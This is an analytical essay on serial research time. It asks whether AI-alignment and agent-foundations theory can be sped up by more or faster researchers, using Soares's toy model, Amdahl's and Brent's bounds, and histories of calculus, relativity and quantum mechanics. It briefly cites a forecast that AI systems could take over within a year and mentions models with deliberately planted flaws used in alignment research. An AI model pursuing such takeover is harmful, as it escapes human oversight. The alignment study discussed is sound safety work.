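# Serial research time: can foundational theory be sped up by more researchers or faster AI?

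## The claim that some theory needs a minimum number of years

Serial time is the time research takes because its steps have to come one after another. A mathematician may need a definition before there is any theorem to prove, and may need a failed proof to see that the definition was wrong. A colleague who joins early can't start from the failed proof, because it doesn't exist yet. Some AI safety researchers hold that the theory they need takes so much serial time that no budget or headcount could produce it quickly. Others reply that past theories often came quickly, or that AI systems that think faster than people will get through the same steps in far less time.

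### Alignment and agent foundations

Alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals that their developers or users intend. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) call aligning superintelligent AI an unsolved problem and point out that nobody can measure alignment directly. A developer cannot put a powerful system somewhere it could do serious harm and watch whether it does. Researchers therefore study stand-ins, such as honesty tests or models with deliberately planted flaws, and have to judge how far the results carry over.

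Agent foundations, a small and more theoretical branch of this work, uses mathematical and conceptual research to study what goals, beliefs and decisions are for an idealized agent. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains the field's subject with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game. He sees the game only through the screen, acts on it only through the controller, can hold every possible game in his head, and never has to think about himself. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a good theory of agents like Alexei. It is a formula for an agent that considers every environment a computer program could produce, gives more weight to those produced by shorter programs, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot store a full model of it. She can also alter herself,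 and she is made of the same stuff as everything around her. Nobody has a comparable theory of agents like Emmy, and any real AI system is in her position. Demski and Garrabrant divide what is missing into four subproblems: how such an agent should choose, how it can model a world bigger than itself, how it can build a smarter successor that keeps to its goals, and how it can stop its own parts from working against it.

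In one example, an agent that wants money can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. It searches for proofs about what each choice would bring, takes the five if it finds a proof that the five pays more, and otherwise takes the ten. Given enough time to search, this agent always takes the five. Consider the sentence "if I take the five I get five, and if I take the ten I get nothing". If there were a proof of this sentence, the agent would find it and take the five. The first half of the sentence would then be true, and so would the second, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So the agent can show that a proof of the sentence would make the sentence true. Martin Löb proved that whenever a system can show this about a sentence, it can prove the sentence. The agent therefore finds a proof of the sentence and takes the five.

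More searching does not help, because the agent has made no mistake. We lack an account of what "if I took the other bill" means for an agent that can predict its own choice. Such an account would be a foundational insight, meaning a new concept or framework that lets a field state its problem properly, rather than an answer to a question that is already well posed. The claim about serial time is mostly about insights of this sort.

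Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, describes the daily work as reading mathematics, pacing about and trying to prove theorems, and reports never having felt the need to run an experiment. On this view the field already has the facts and needs to understand them, much as Alan Turing needed no laboratory for his 1936 paper on computation. A long reply beneath the essay disputes this on the grounds that theory without experiments has a poor record, and that computation may be the only subject to have fitted mathematics so neatly. The field is also tiny. Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2025), in *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU*, planned their March 2026 conference for about 35 people. Altair hopes that if the field grew as large as nuclear physics or cosmology, it might achieve as much as they did, which assumes that more researchers would help.

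### Why the speed of theory matters now

The need to hurry depends on how soon powerful AI will arrive, and several forecasters now think it is very close. METR, an independent evaluator, found in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because AI was helping with the research. METR also said that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that the evidence allowed more than one reading. Days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Less than three months earlier, even the one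 who expected this soonest had given it only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

These are forecasts, and they rely heavily on that one report. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects reactions ranging from open scepticism to a warning by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. But anyone who takes even the middle of that range seriously has to ask what theory could be ready in a year or two.

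### Soares's toy model

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the argument its best-known form in 2022. He was answering researchers who admit that their work makes AI more capable but say it is good on balance because it advances alignment even more. Soares thought this was a bad trade almost regardless of the ratio. He argued that faster progress in AI leaves fewer years for research that has to be done in sequence, while the alignment work gained is mostly work that many people could have done in parallel anyway.

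Total work is all the labour a project needs, measured in person-years, or in agent-years when AI systems do it. Calendar time is the time that passes on an ordinary clock, regardless of who is thinking or how fast. Serial time is the time a project would still need no matter how many workers were added.

Soares supposes that aligning an advanced AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into 180 pieces of five years each, so 180 people could finish them in five years. (More realistically, he says, it would take 1,800 people ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half of the time. That is 18,000 person-years of effort for 900 of useful work.) The other 100 person-years fall into four pieces of 25 years each, none of which can be finished faster.

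If no effort is wasted, forty people can finish the project in 25 years. Four of them take the long pieces, and the other 36 each do five short pieces in a row. With *n* people, the project takes at least 1,000/*n* years or 25 years, whichever is longer.

| People | Total work divided by people | Years until everything is finished |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 years | 100 |
| 20 | 50 years | 50 |
| 40 | 25 years | 25 |
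| 200 | 5 years | 25 |
| 1,000 | 1 year | 25 |

Up to forty people, doubling the staff halves the time. Beyond forty it does nothing at all.

If advanced AI is 26 years away, the work can be finished with a year to spare. If something brings that date forward by two years, only 24 remain, and each long piece will be one year short. By then the researchers may have finished all 900 person-years of the divisible work and 96 of the remaining 100, or 99.6 per cent of the total, but they still won't have what they need. This is why Soares counts the loss of two years as fatal even if all 900 person-years of divisible work were done for the researchers in exchange.

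Soares assumes, without saying so, that the four long pieces can be worked on at the same time. Done one after another, they would take 100 years, so the project would be hopeless with 26 years left, and losing two of those years would make no difference. If two of the pieces had to wait for the other two, the total would be 50 years. Soares does not say what the four pieces are or why they should be independent, and the real field gives some reason to doubt that they would be: Demski and Garrabrant insist that their own four subproblems are entangled aspects of one problem. To work out how long a theory must take, one therefore needs a graph of which pieces depend on which, as well as the length of each piece.

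The 25 years are an assumption as well. Soares says the model simplifies his real picture. He means to defend the claims that serial time is scarce and that people who count only total work will overlook it.

### His grounds for thinking theory serial

As a rule of thumb, Soares says alignment work is easier to divide among many people the closer it is to observing how existing systems behave, and harder the more it depends on having the right concepts. His clearest example of divisible work is what he calls AI psychologizing, in which many people with good tools for looking inside a model study how it thinks. They seldom have to wait for one another's observations. Automated researchers, AI systems that do research with little or no human direction, already work roughly this way. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), five agents simultaneously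 work on the same known flaw in a model, post their scores to a shared leaderboard, and stop after 48 hours, or sooner if the scores stop rising. They can work in parallel because the leaderboard lets every agent see right away whether a method has helped.

His argument about theory draws on history. He finds it hard to imagine general relativity, or Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, without someone withdrawing for a few years to rework the concepts. He also thinks that fields often form around slightly wrong ideas, which a new generation of researchers then has to replace. He doubts that alignment researchers "stack", by which he means that four times as many would finish in about a quarter of the time.

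Soares offers this as an impression of how science has gone. It makes long chains of insight plausible but doesn't establish how long the chain for alignment is. One reader objected that his examples all come from mathematics and theory, whereas engineering speeds up a great deal in wartime. A defender answered that engineering begins once somebody knows how the thing could work in principle, and that alignment hasn't reached that point. The two sides agree about engineering but disagree about whether alignment is ready for it. A rough craft of alignment might also be good enough for the next generation of systems without any deep theory. In that case, Soares could be right about theory and the deadline still wouldn't be a constraint.

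Soares answers the hope of a late rush with an invented conversation. A researcher who builds more capable AI promises to stop at the brink, and argues that a real artificial mind will be far easier to study than an imaginary one. Soares replies that little time will remain by then, because several groups tend to find the same thing at once, laboratories publish too much and guard their secrets badly, and excited people talk themselves into going on. The researcher concedes that few calendar years will remain but expects many more researcher-years, because the best minds, the money and the public's attention will all have arrived. Soares sets aside his doubts about that and says the plan still fails because it assumes that alignment needs little serial labour. If the field has to rebuild its concepts three times before it sees the problem clearly, he argues, five years are unlikely to be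 enough, however many researchers it has. Even the toy model's 25 years seem fast to him for that.

The researcher in this conversation expects only human newcomers, though, and each of them can do at most a year of thinking in a calendar year. Automated researchers could do more than a year's thinking in that time.

### More researchers, faster researchers, better researchers

Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013), wrote that the most likely obstacle to safe ("friendly") AI was the "total serial research depth" of the theory behind it. He thought builders of unsafe AI could combine many separate pieces of work, so a richer world with more people working would help them more. He concluded that slow economic growth was good news. Katja Grace, in *Economic growth and parallelization of work*, granted his other assumptions but drew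 the opposite conclusion. If the economy grows and the population does not, each person gets more done in a lifetime. One person can then do, in sequence, work that would otherwise have passed between several people, which favours projects that are hard to divide. She notes that her argument fails if growth speeds up other things but does not improve people's ability to think.

Yudkowsky was considering more researchers, while Grace was considering faster ones. Adding researchers shortens only the work that people can do in parallel, so the project still takes at least the serial time. Faster researchers also shorten the serial steps, to the extent that those steps consist of thinking. Better researchers may need fewer steps. If the 25 years are spent rebuilding a field's concepts three times, someone who could skip one rebuilding would save about eight years without thinking any faster.

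People run these together because total work does not distinguish them. Take 12,000 automated researchers that think at human speed and let them work for a month. They supply 1,000 agent-years, all that the toy model asks for. But none of them has had more than a month to think, and they cannot finish even one of the five-year pieces, let alone a 25-year one. Now take 40 automated researchers that think 300 times as fast as a person, again for a month. The total is the same 1,000 agent-years, but each has had 25 years of thought, and if thinking is all the work requires, the project is complete. (The 300 is there to make the sum come out. It is not an estimate of any real system.)

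*Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research*, a 2020 forum thread, points to an interview in which Christiano appears to reject the idea that safety work is harder to divide among researchers than other AI research. "Theory is serial" and "AI will supply the labour" are both too general to plan with. Judging whether human or automated researchers can finish a given theory in a given time requires knowing the order of the steps and roughly how long such steps have taken before, then estimating how much of that time extra researchers or faster thinking would remove.

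## Working out which steps must wait for earlier ones

Planners often draw a job as a graph. Each step is a point, labelled with the time it takes, and an arrow runs from one step to another if the second can't start until the first is finished. Computer scientists use the same kind of graph to work out how fast a program could run on many processors. Two numbers from the graph matter most. The total work, *W*, is the sum of the times for all the steps. The longest chain, *D*, is the time taken by the slowest sequence of dependent steps. In Soares's toy model, *W* was 1,000 person-years and *D* was 25 years.

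### A project with six steps

Suppose a small theory needs the following steps, and only one person can work on a step at a time.

| Step | Years | Must wait for |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Draft a definition | 4 | nothing |
| 2. Find where the definition fails and repair it | 5 | step 1 |
| 3. Prove the main theorem | 3 | steps 2 and 4 |
| 4. Prove a lemma in older mathematics | 6 | nothing |
| 5. Collect examples | 6 | nothing |
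| 6. Write software to calculate with them | 6 | nothing |

The steps add up to 30 person-years, so *W* = 30. The longest chain runs through steps 1, 2 and 3 and takes 12 years, so *D* = 12. (The other route to the theorem, through the lemma, takes nine.)

As in Soares's model, *p* people need at least max(*W*/*p*, *D*) years, the longer of *W*/*p* and *D*. For three people, *W*/*p* is only 10 years, but the chain takes 12, so they need at least 12 years.

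The project's length also has an upper limit, which computer scientists credit to Richard Brent's 1974 paper *The Parallel Evaluation of General Arithmetic Expressions*. The limit holds as long as nobody sits idle when there is a step they could start. Whenever someone is idle, every available step already has a person on it, including the next step of the longest remaining chain. That chain is therefore getting shorter, so the periods when someone is idle can't add up to more than *D* years. In the worst case, they last the full *D* years with only one person working, which leaves *W* − *D* person-years of work for when everyone is busy. The whole project then takes (*W* − *D*)/*p* + *D* years.

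For three people this comes to 18/3 + 12 = 18 years, and they could reach either limit. If one of them starts with the definition and continues through steps 2 and 3 while the other two finish the remaining steps, the project takes 12 years, which is as long as a thousand people would need. If all three begin with steps 4, 5 and 6, nobody starts the definition until year six, and the project takes 18 years.

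### Amdahl's law

Amdahl (1967), a computer designer at IBM, made the same argument about processors. About 40 per cent of the instructions computers executed were for housekeeping, such as moving data around, which seemed to require doing steps in sequence. He thought a specialised machine might halve that share but was unlikely to cut it to a third of its size. On those figures, adding processors could make a computer at most five to seven times as fast.

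His paper has no equations, but the law that now carries his name is easy to derive. Let *f* be the fraction of the work that has to happen in sequence. One worker takes *W* years. With *p* workers the sequential part still takes *fW*, and the rest takes (1 − *f*)*W*/*p*. Dividing the first time by the second gives the speed-up:

1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*p*)

As *p* grows, this approaches 1/*f* but never exceeds it. In the six-step project *f* is 12/30, or 0.4. Three people are then 1.67 times as fast as one and finish in 18 years. No number of people can be more than 2.5 times as fast, so the project takes at least 12 years. These match Brent's figures because Amdahl's law becomes Brent's upper limit when *f* is replaced by *D*/*W*. It gives the pessimistic figure for three people because it adds the time for the chain to the time for the divisible work, as if nobody did any of that work while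 the chain was in progress.

Amdahl concluded that effort spent on parallel processing is wasted unless sequential processing speeds up by nearly as much. But the fraction *f* depends on the size of the job. If extra workers take on a bigger problem, the divisible part usually grows faster than the sequential part, so the workers stay useful for longer. This helps little when someone needs one particular theory by a certain date.

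### What makes a step wait

The arrows are harder to justify than the arithmetic. They look most solid in a proof, where a theorem that depends on a lemma isn't proved until the lemma is, but even there mathematicians can assume the lemma and work on later steps first. In 1986 Kenneth Ribet proved the last step in the argument for Fermat's Last Theorem by showing that the theorem would follow from a conjecture about elliptic curves, a family of cubic equations. Andrew Wiles, with help from Richard Taylor, didn't prove enough of the conjecture to complete the argument until eight years later, in 1994.

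Researchers can't assume a missing concept in this way. One of the best-known questions in computer science is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. Nobody could have started on it in 1930, because nobody had precisely defined computation or how long one takes. The agent choosing between the five- and ten-dollar bills presents a similar problem. Until someone can say what "if I took the other bill" means for that agent, the question of how two such agents should bargain isn't fully stated.

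A third kind of arrow comes from results that show people where to look. The conjecture that Wiles proved had been open to anyone for decades, but he took it up after hearing what Ribet had done. Extra work can shorten this kind of wait, because people who don't know where to look can try many places at once. Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, studied projects with many possible approaches, each with a low chance of success, and showed how scheduling can reduce the expected time. Suppose each approach takes one person a year and has a one-in-ten chance of working. Trying them one after another takes ten years on average. Trying ten at a time takes about a year and a half, but uses about 15 person-years of work instead of ten.

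The extra work needed to avoid waiting for earlier results varies a great deal from one problem to another. *Non-adaptive vs Adaptive Queries in the Dense Graph Testing Model* (Goldreich and Wigderson) compares two ways of testing whether a network has some property by asking which of its points are joined. One tester picks each question after seeing the earlier answers, and the other has to fix all its questions in advance. Fixing them in advance never takes more than about the square of the number, so a hundred questions might become ten thousand. Some properties require nearly that many, while others require almost no extra questions. *Parallelization does not Accelerate Convex Optimization* (Balkanski and Singer, 2018) shows that extra work helps much less when the task is to find the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function by measuring it. Even a huge batch of measurements in every round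 doesn't speed up the search in general, though the same approach had brought exponential gains for other kinds of optimization.

In the forum thread *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work*, Nathan Helm-Burger suggests setting up a hundred or a thousand small teams to work on alignment and assuming that perhaps one per cent will succeed. The person who had asked the question replied that this doesn't quite answer it, since it amounts to running many serial researchers side by side and hoping that one succeeds. I think the reply is right if even a successful attempt takes twenty years. But if most of the twenty years would be spent on approaches that fail, the extra teams save a lot of time. A more modest answer in the thread is to cook for the researcher, mow the lawn, and have an expert on call to answer questions. This helps because a step that looks like five years of thought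 may include a year of looking things up, which somebody else can do.

### Tasks that seem to be serial whatever the method

A long chain of steps may only mean that the plan is bad. Adding up 1,024 numbers one after another takes 1,023 additions in a row. Adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on, takes ten rounds. Brent's paper, which is mainly about rearrangements of this sort, shows that a computer with enough processors can evaluate any expression that combines *n* numbers by addition, multiplication and division in about 4 log₂ *n* steps, however deeply the brackets are nested. For 1,024 numbers that is about 40 steps. Showing that a task is serial therefore requires showing that every way of doing it contains a long chain.

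Computer scientists have a precise version of this claim. P is the class of problems that one processor can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. Some of these problems, such as adding up a list of numbers, can be solved vastly faster with many processors. A problem in P is "P-complete" if a vast speed-up for it would bring one for every other problem in P. The standard example is computing the output of a circuit of logic gates in which each gate takes its inputs from earlier gates. Most computer scientists believe that no arrangement of processors can vastly speed up this computation for all such circuits, but nobody has proved it.

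In 1996 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner applied this idea in time-lock puzzles, which are meant to keep a message secret for a set time. To open one, a computer squares a number, keeps the remainder after dividing by a large fixed number, squares that remainder, and so on, perhaps trillions of times. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so adding a second computer doesn't help. Rivest published a puzzle in 1999 that he expected to take about 35 years. The programmer Bernard Fabrot solved it in 2019 after about three and a half years of computing. He did every squaring, but his processor was faster than Rivest had planned for.

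So it is reasonable to believe that some tasks are serial, but it doesn't follow that insight is. P-completeness applies to whole families of exactly specified problems, and a family can be hard to split up in general while many of its members are easy to split up. A new theory is a single case, and nobody can specify it in advance. Nor has anyone shown that finding a good concept is as hard to split up as evaluating a circuit. Even in the time-lock puzzle, anyone who knows the two prime factors of the fixed number can skip almost all the squarings. Many computers can share the search for those factors, so the puzzle is safe only because the search would still take too long.

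Insight also leaves more room for guessing than repeated squaring does. The remainder after a trillion squarings has hundreds of digits, so nobody will guess it by luck. But someone might guess a useful definition before working through the failures that would have led to it, and others could then check that it helps. With enough people guessing, researchers might skip several steps in the chain. How many they skip depends on how good the guesses are, because no one can try every possibility. The economist Phil Trammell makes this point about AI models in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). If a model had ten trillion one-bit parameters, storing every possible version would take a structure so large that light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

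### Drawing the graph before the work is done

All of this assumes that we have the graph. I could write it down for the six-step project, but nobody can do that for a theory that doesn't exist yet, because the steps that matter most are the concepts still missing. A graph drawn today leaves those out, so the chain looks too short. It may also contain steps that a better concept would make unnecessary, which makes the chain look too long, and we can't tell which error is larger. Amdahl saw the same problem in hardware. He wrote that it is hard to foresee how engineers will get past a bottleneck, because if it were easy they would already have done it, but that they had always managed so far.

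One reader of Soares's post turned this into an objection, arguing that advice to put serial work first assumes an all-knowing allocator who assigns every research hour to the right problem, while real institutions make mistakes. The knowledge of where to send people may also come from work that many people can share, in which case the distinction between serial and parallel work no longer holds.

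I think the second half of this is correct, but the distinction still holds. Suppose that in the six-step project nobody can tell which definition to draft until the examples have been collected. Step 5 then comes before step 1, and the longest chain grows from 12 years to 18. But if six people can share the collecting, it takes one year instead of six, and the chain falls to 13 years. Work that looked like a side job is now on the longest chain, but extra people can still shorten it. How much this matters for agent foundations depends on whether Altair is right that the field already has the facts it needs.

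The defender's answer that alignment hasn't reached the engineering stage also applies here. Even a perfect allocator needs a list of pieces of work to assign. If nobody can say what solving alignment would involve, nobody can write that list, and most newcomers will have to guess what to work on. This is a good reason to expect extra people to help less now than they will later, but it doesn't tell us how long the present stage will last.

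### Checking whether past improvements depended on each other

Past research might suggest how long chains of dependent steps usually are, but even a complete record doesn't show which steps depended on which earlier ones. In *GitSwarm* (2026), AI agents work on research tasks lasting several hours and keep their experiments in a shared repository. The paper cautions that steady improvement doesn't show which earlier experiments informed later decisions. To find out, somebody has to trace the dependencies through the agents' records.

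Trammell has proposed a more direct test, inspired by Goldreich and Wigderson. It would take a series of past improvements and check how separable they are, meaning how far each works without the others. Different people could have found separable improvements at the same time, but researchers probably had to find improvements in sequence if they help only in combination. He suggests trying the test on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible.

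The contest suits the test because each improvement is a change to a program that anyone can undo. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists such changes with the time each one saved: three seconds for a faster attention routine, a second and a half for dropping one layer, half a second for a new way of filtering what the model attends to. To test two of them, a researcher would train the model four times, with neither change, with each one alone, and with both. If one change saves three seconds alone, the other saves one, and together they save four, two teams could have found them in the same week. But if the second saves nothing until the first is in place, a team that tried it early would have thrown it away. The published list isn't enough for this test because it gives only one figure for each change. Ten changes make 1,024 possible combinations, so in practice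 a researcher would have to settle for testing pairs and small groups.

The answer may also depend on the size of the model. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* reports earlier experiments in which new algorithms brought larger gains as models were trained with more computing power. A change that looks worthless when tested on a small model might therefore help a lot on a big one.

A bigger problem is that an improvement can work without an earlier one even though someone thought of it only because the earlier one had worked, much as Wiles took up an old conjecture because of Ribet's theorem. So the test can show that a chain of steps was shorter than it looked, but not that many researchers working in parallel would have found all the steps at once. For theory, there is no program to rerun. The closest substitute is to take a finished theory, ask which of its ideas make sense without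 the earlier ones, and look up when people had them.

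## Estimating the minimum time from how past theories were made

Historians have dated the ideas behind several finished theories closely enough to show which ideas required earlier ones. A theory's elapsed time runs from when someone first posed the problem to when someone solved it. Its working time excludes the years when nobody was seriously trying. Working time is the better guide to the longest chain, *D*, because a problem can go unstudied for a century and then be solved in five years.

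Working time can still overstate *D* because people make avoidable mistakes. If a group finished in ten years, the chain was at most ten years long, given what they had when they started.

### The foundations of calculus

Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz invented calculus in the late seventeenth century but could not say exactly what its basic quantities were. To find a body's speed at an instant, they divided a small distance by a small time and let the time shrink to nothing. In 1734 the philosopher George Berkeley objected that the small time can't be zero when we divide by it, yet has to be zero when we drop it from the answer. Augustin-Louis Cauchy removed the difficulty in the 1820s by treating a limit as a claim about inequalities. However small an error we allow, the ratio stays within that error of the limit once the time is short enough. Grabiner (1983), in *Who Gave You the Epsilon?*,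 counts about 150 years from the invention of calculus to this definition.

For most of that time hardly anybody was working on the problem. Eighteenth-century mathematicians were getting new results and were usually right. Leonhard Euler, for example, correctly found that 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6 by treating an infinite series as if it were an ordinary polynomial, which he had no justification for doing. According to Grabiner, interest in foundations grew towards the end of the century, partly because leading mathematicians feared that the old methods would stop producing new results. Many of them had also moved from royal courts to teaching jobs, where they had to explain what a derivative is. In 1784 Joseph-Louis Lagrange and his colleagues at the Berlin Academy offered a prize for a solution. Cauchy's first book on the subject came out 37 years later.

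During that century, however, mathematicians who wanted to estimate errors in approximations developed the algebra of inequalities that Cauchy later needed. Jean d'Alembert, for example, took a fixed number of terms of a series and worked out how large the remaining error could be. Cauchy instead asked how many terms would bring the error below any chosen size. Grabiner observes in *The Changing Concept of Change* that mathematicians began by using the derivative and only defined it at the end. A team that set out to answer Berkeley in 1734 would have had to develop much of this algebra itself.

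The work after Cauchy looks more like a real chain. In 1821 he published a proof that a convergent infinite sum of continuous functions is continuous. Five years later Niels Henrik Abel gave apparent exceptions. To repair the theorem, mathematicians needed uniform convergence, meaning that the sum approaches its limit at a common rate everywhere. Karl Weierstrass used it in a paper he wrote in 1841 but didn't publish until 1894, and George Stokes and Philipp Seidel independently reached similar ideas later in the 1840s. Cauchy had also assumed that the number line has no gaps. Richard Dedekind and Georg Cantor published separate constructions of such a line in 1872, and Weierstrass taught a rigorous version of analysis in Berlin.

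Somebody can also find an answer that few others notice. In 1817, Bernard Bolzano gave a definition of continuity much like Cauchy's, but few mathematicians knew of his work until the 1860s.

### General relativity

Albert Einstein took eight years to develop general relativity. *Albert Einstein's 1916 Review Article on General Relativity* (Sauer, 2004) divides this work into three steps. In 1907 Einstein realised that someone in a closed box can't tell whether the box is resting in a gravitational field or accelerating through empty space, which is called the equivalence principle. In 1912 he represented gravity with the metric tensor, a set of numbers at each point that fixes distances and times between nearby events. In November 1915 he published the final field equations. These relate the metric tensor to the matter present, so nobody could have written them in this form without it.

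Einstein worked on gravity for four to six of the eight years, depending on whether we count the time he spent thinking about it while working mainly on something else. Straumann (2011) says in *Einstein's 'Zürich Notebook' and his Journey to General Relativity* that Einstein worked mainly on quantum puzzles until 1911, but Einstein later recalled thinking about gravitation constantly from 1909.

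Part of the delay was because Einstein didn't know the mathematics he needed, which Bernhard Riemann, Elwin Christoffel, Gregorio Ricci and Tullio Levi-Civita had worked out by 1901. In 1912 he asked his old friend Marcel Grossmann, a professor of geometry in Zurich, for help, and Grossmann soon found it in the literature.

Late that year the two men considered equations very close to the final ones and dropped them. Straumann blames this partly on Einstein's mistaken conviction that a weak, unchanging gravitational field leaves space flat. They published different equations in 1913. When Einstein and Michele Besso used these to calculate an unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit, they got five-twelfths of the figure that Einstein would get in 1915, but he kept the theory. In September 1915 he found that it failed a test involving rotation, and in October he found a mistake in his argument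 that no other equations would work. He then replaced the theory in four papers on consecutive Thursdays.

Straumann says the wrong turn delayed Einstein by almost three years. If so, the chain could have taken under two years from when he returned to gravity in 1911. Janssen and Renn (2015), in *Arch and scaffold*, give the 1913 theory more credit. While defending it, Einstein had built a general method for deriving field equations consistent with energy conservation. In 1915 he could keep the method, change his definition of the gravitational field, and derive new equations that he knew would conserve energy. On this account, some of the three years went into a step he needed. The two accounts differ on how far he could have got in 1912 without that method, and the historical record can't settle this.

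More researchers might not have caught the mistake sooner, since even David Hilbert, a first-rate mathematician who worked very fast, at first adopted it from Einstein. Hilbert heard Einstein lecture on the theory in the summer of 1915 and presented his own equations on 20 November, five days before Einstein presented the final ones. Janssen and Renn report that the page proofs of Hilbert's paper still contain a restriction based on one of Einstein's mistaken arguments. Hilbert removed it before the paper appeared the following March.

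### Grothendieck and algebraic geometry

In 1949 André Weil conjectured that the numbers of solutions to polynomial equations in finite number systems follow certain patterns, which looked like those that come from counting the holes in a surface. But the usual methods for counting holes depend on continuity, which finite number systems lack. Most mathematicians could not see how to attack the problem until they had a new concept of a hole.

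Jean-Pierre Serre brought some of the necessary methods into algebraic geometry in 1955. Three years later Alexander Grothendieck announced a plan to rebuild the subject on schemes, a much more general kind of geometric object. In the early 1960s he, Michael Artin and others developed étale cohomology, which counts holes in schemes without relying on continuity. By the middle of the decade they had proved all but the hardest of Weil's conjectures. Grothendieck's former student Pierre Deligne proved the last one in 1973. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) includes the Weil conjectures in a table of proved conjectures, with 24 years from statement to proof.

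The Weil conjectures are the best evidence for the view that frameworks take a long time, because neglect explains so little of the time they took. Some of the best mathematicians in the world worked on them almost without a break from 1958 to 1973. Grothendieck led a large seminar in these years, and Jean Dieudonné helped him write up the results, whereas Soares imagines him withdrawing to rework the concepts. Even with all this help, the main steps had to be done in order, since étale cohomology needed schemes and Deligne's proof needed étale cohomology.

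Even so, the graph would have been hard to draw in advance. Bernard Dwork proved one of the conjectures in 1960 without using the new geometry, and Deligne proved the last one by a different route from the one Grothendieck had planned.

### Quantum mechanics

Quantum mechanics is the usual example of a theory developed quickly. *P.A.M. Dirac and the Discovery of Quantum Mechanics* (2010) gives the dates when journals received the first papers. Werner Heisenberg's arrived on 29 July 1925, and a paper by Max Born and Pascual Jordan that put his idea into proper mathematical form arrived on 27 September. Paul Dirac's version followed on 7 November, and a joint paper by Born, Heisenberg and Jordan on 16 November. Erwin Schrödinger published his wave equation in early 1926. In January 1928, two and a half years after Heisenberg's first paper, Dirac produced a quantum equation for the electron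 that was consistent with special relativity.

Physicists repeatedly made the same discoveries at about the same time. *Quantization is a mystery* (2012) recounts that Jordan and Dirac independently derived the central equation relating position and momentum in 1925. Jordan, Enrico Fermi and Dirac also each worked out how large numbers of electrons behave. *Pascual Jordan, his contributions to quantum mechanics and his legacy* describes how a mishap delayed Jordan's manuscript until Fermi's and Dirac's papers were already in press.

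Schrödinger also reached the theory by a different route, starting from Louis de Broglie's idea that matter behaves like a wave, which Heisenberg hadn't used. In an anecdote from *From Heisenberg and Schrödinger to the P vs. NP Problem* (2025), Hilbert laughed at Born and Heisenberg when Schrödinger's equation came out, because they could have had it six months earlier if they had listened to him. When several people reach a result within months of one another, the last step probably wasn't what delayed it.

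But counting from 1925 makes the theory's development look shorter than it was. Max Planck introduced the quantum in 1900, and physicists spent the next 25 years collecting rules that worked but didn't fit together. *Chasing Individuation* (2016) quotes the historian Max Jammer, who called the result "a lamentable hodgepodge". *The Birth of Quantum Mechanics and the Dirac Equation* (2026) points out that Heisenberg and the others relied on that work, and lists predecessors from Planck and Einstein to Niels Bohr and Arthur Compton. The theory took 28 years counting from Planck, or 15 counting from Bohr's 1913 model of the atom.

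Some of those years went into experiments, such as Compton's work on how X-rays scatter off electrons. If Altair is right that agent foundations already has the facts it needs, it won't have to wait for experiments like these. But the field may still be at the hodgepodge stage, and physicists at that stage in 1913 had no way of knowing it would last another twelve years.

### Computation and information

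In 1928 Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a mechanical procedure that would decide whether any formula of logic is valid. To prove that no such procedure exists, somebody first had to define "mechanical procedure". Kurt Gödel supplied an important tool in 1931 when he gave every formula a number, so that claims about formulas became claims about numbers. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing then answered the question separately in 1936, each with his own definition, and Emil Post described a machine very like Turing's the same year.

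That makes eight years from the question and five from Gödel's paper. Turing himself needed about one year. He learned of the problem from Max Newman's lectures in Cambridge in the spring of 1935 and submitted his paper in May 1936. Church's group in Princeton had been at work for several years by then. Church had suggested a definition to Gödel in 1934, but Gödel rejected it, and he had no convincing reason to accept any definition as the right one until Turing's analysis.

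Claude Shannon's information theory took longer, mostly because he had other things to do. Ralph Hartley had proposed in 1928 that engineers measure information by the logarithm of the number of possible messages. In February 1939 Shannon wrote to the engineer Vannevar Bush that he had been working on a theory of communication off and on. He then finished a doctorate on genetics and spent the war working on aiming guns and on cryptography. He published the theory in 1948. His measure of information took into account the probabilities of different messages, and he proved that every noisy channel has a maximum rate at which people can send information with as few errors as they like. Norbert Wiener published a similar measure of information that year, but not the theorem about noisy channels.

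So the elapsed time was 20 years from Hartley or nine from Shannon's letter, and the working time was less than nine. The estimate also depends on the choice of endpoint. If the endpoint is practical codes that came close to Shannon's limit, rather than the theory, the elapsed time is 45 years longer, because engineers didn't find such codes until the 1990s.

### How long conjectures stay open

A handful of famous theories is a poor sample, so statistics would help. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (Bergal, 2020) reports a study by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. In 2014 the group collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and recorded when each was posed and when, if ever, it was settled. They updated the list in 2020. The conjectures are in a spreadsheet, and the write-up doesn't say how many there are.

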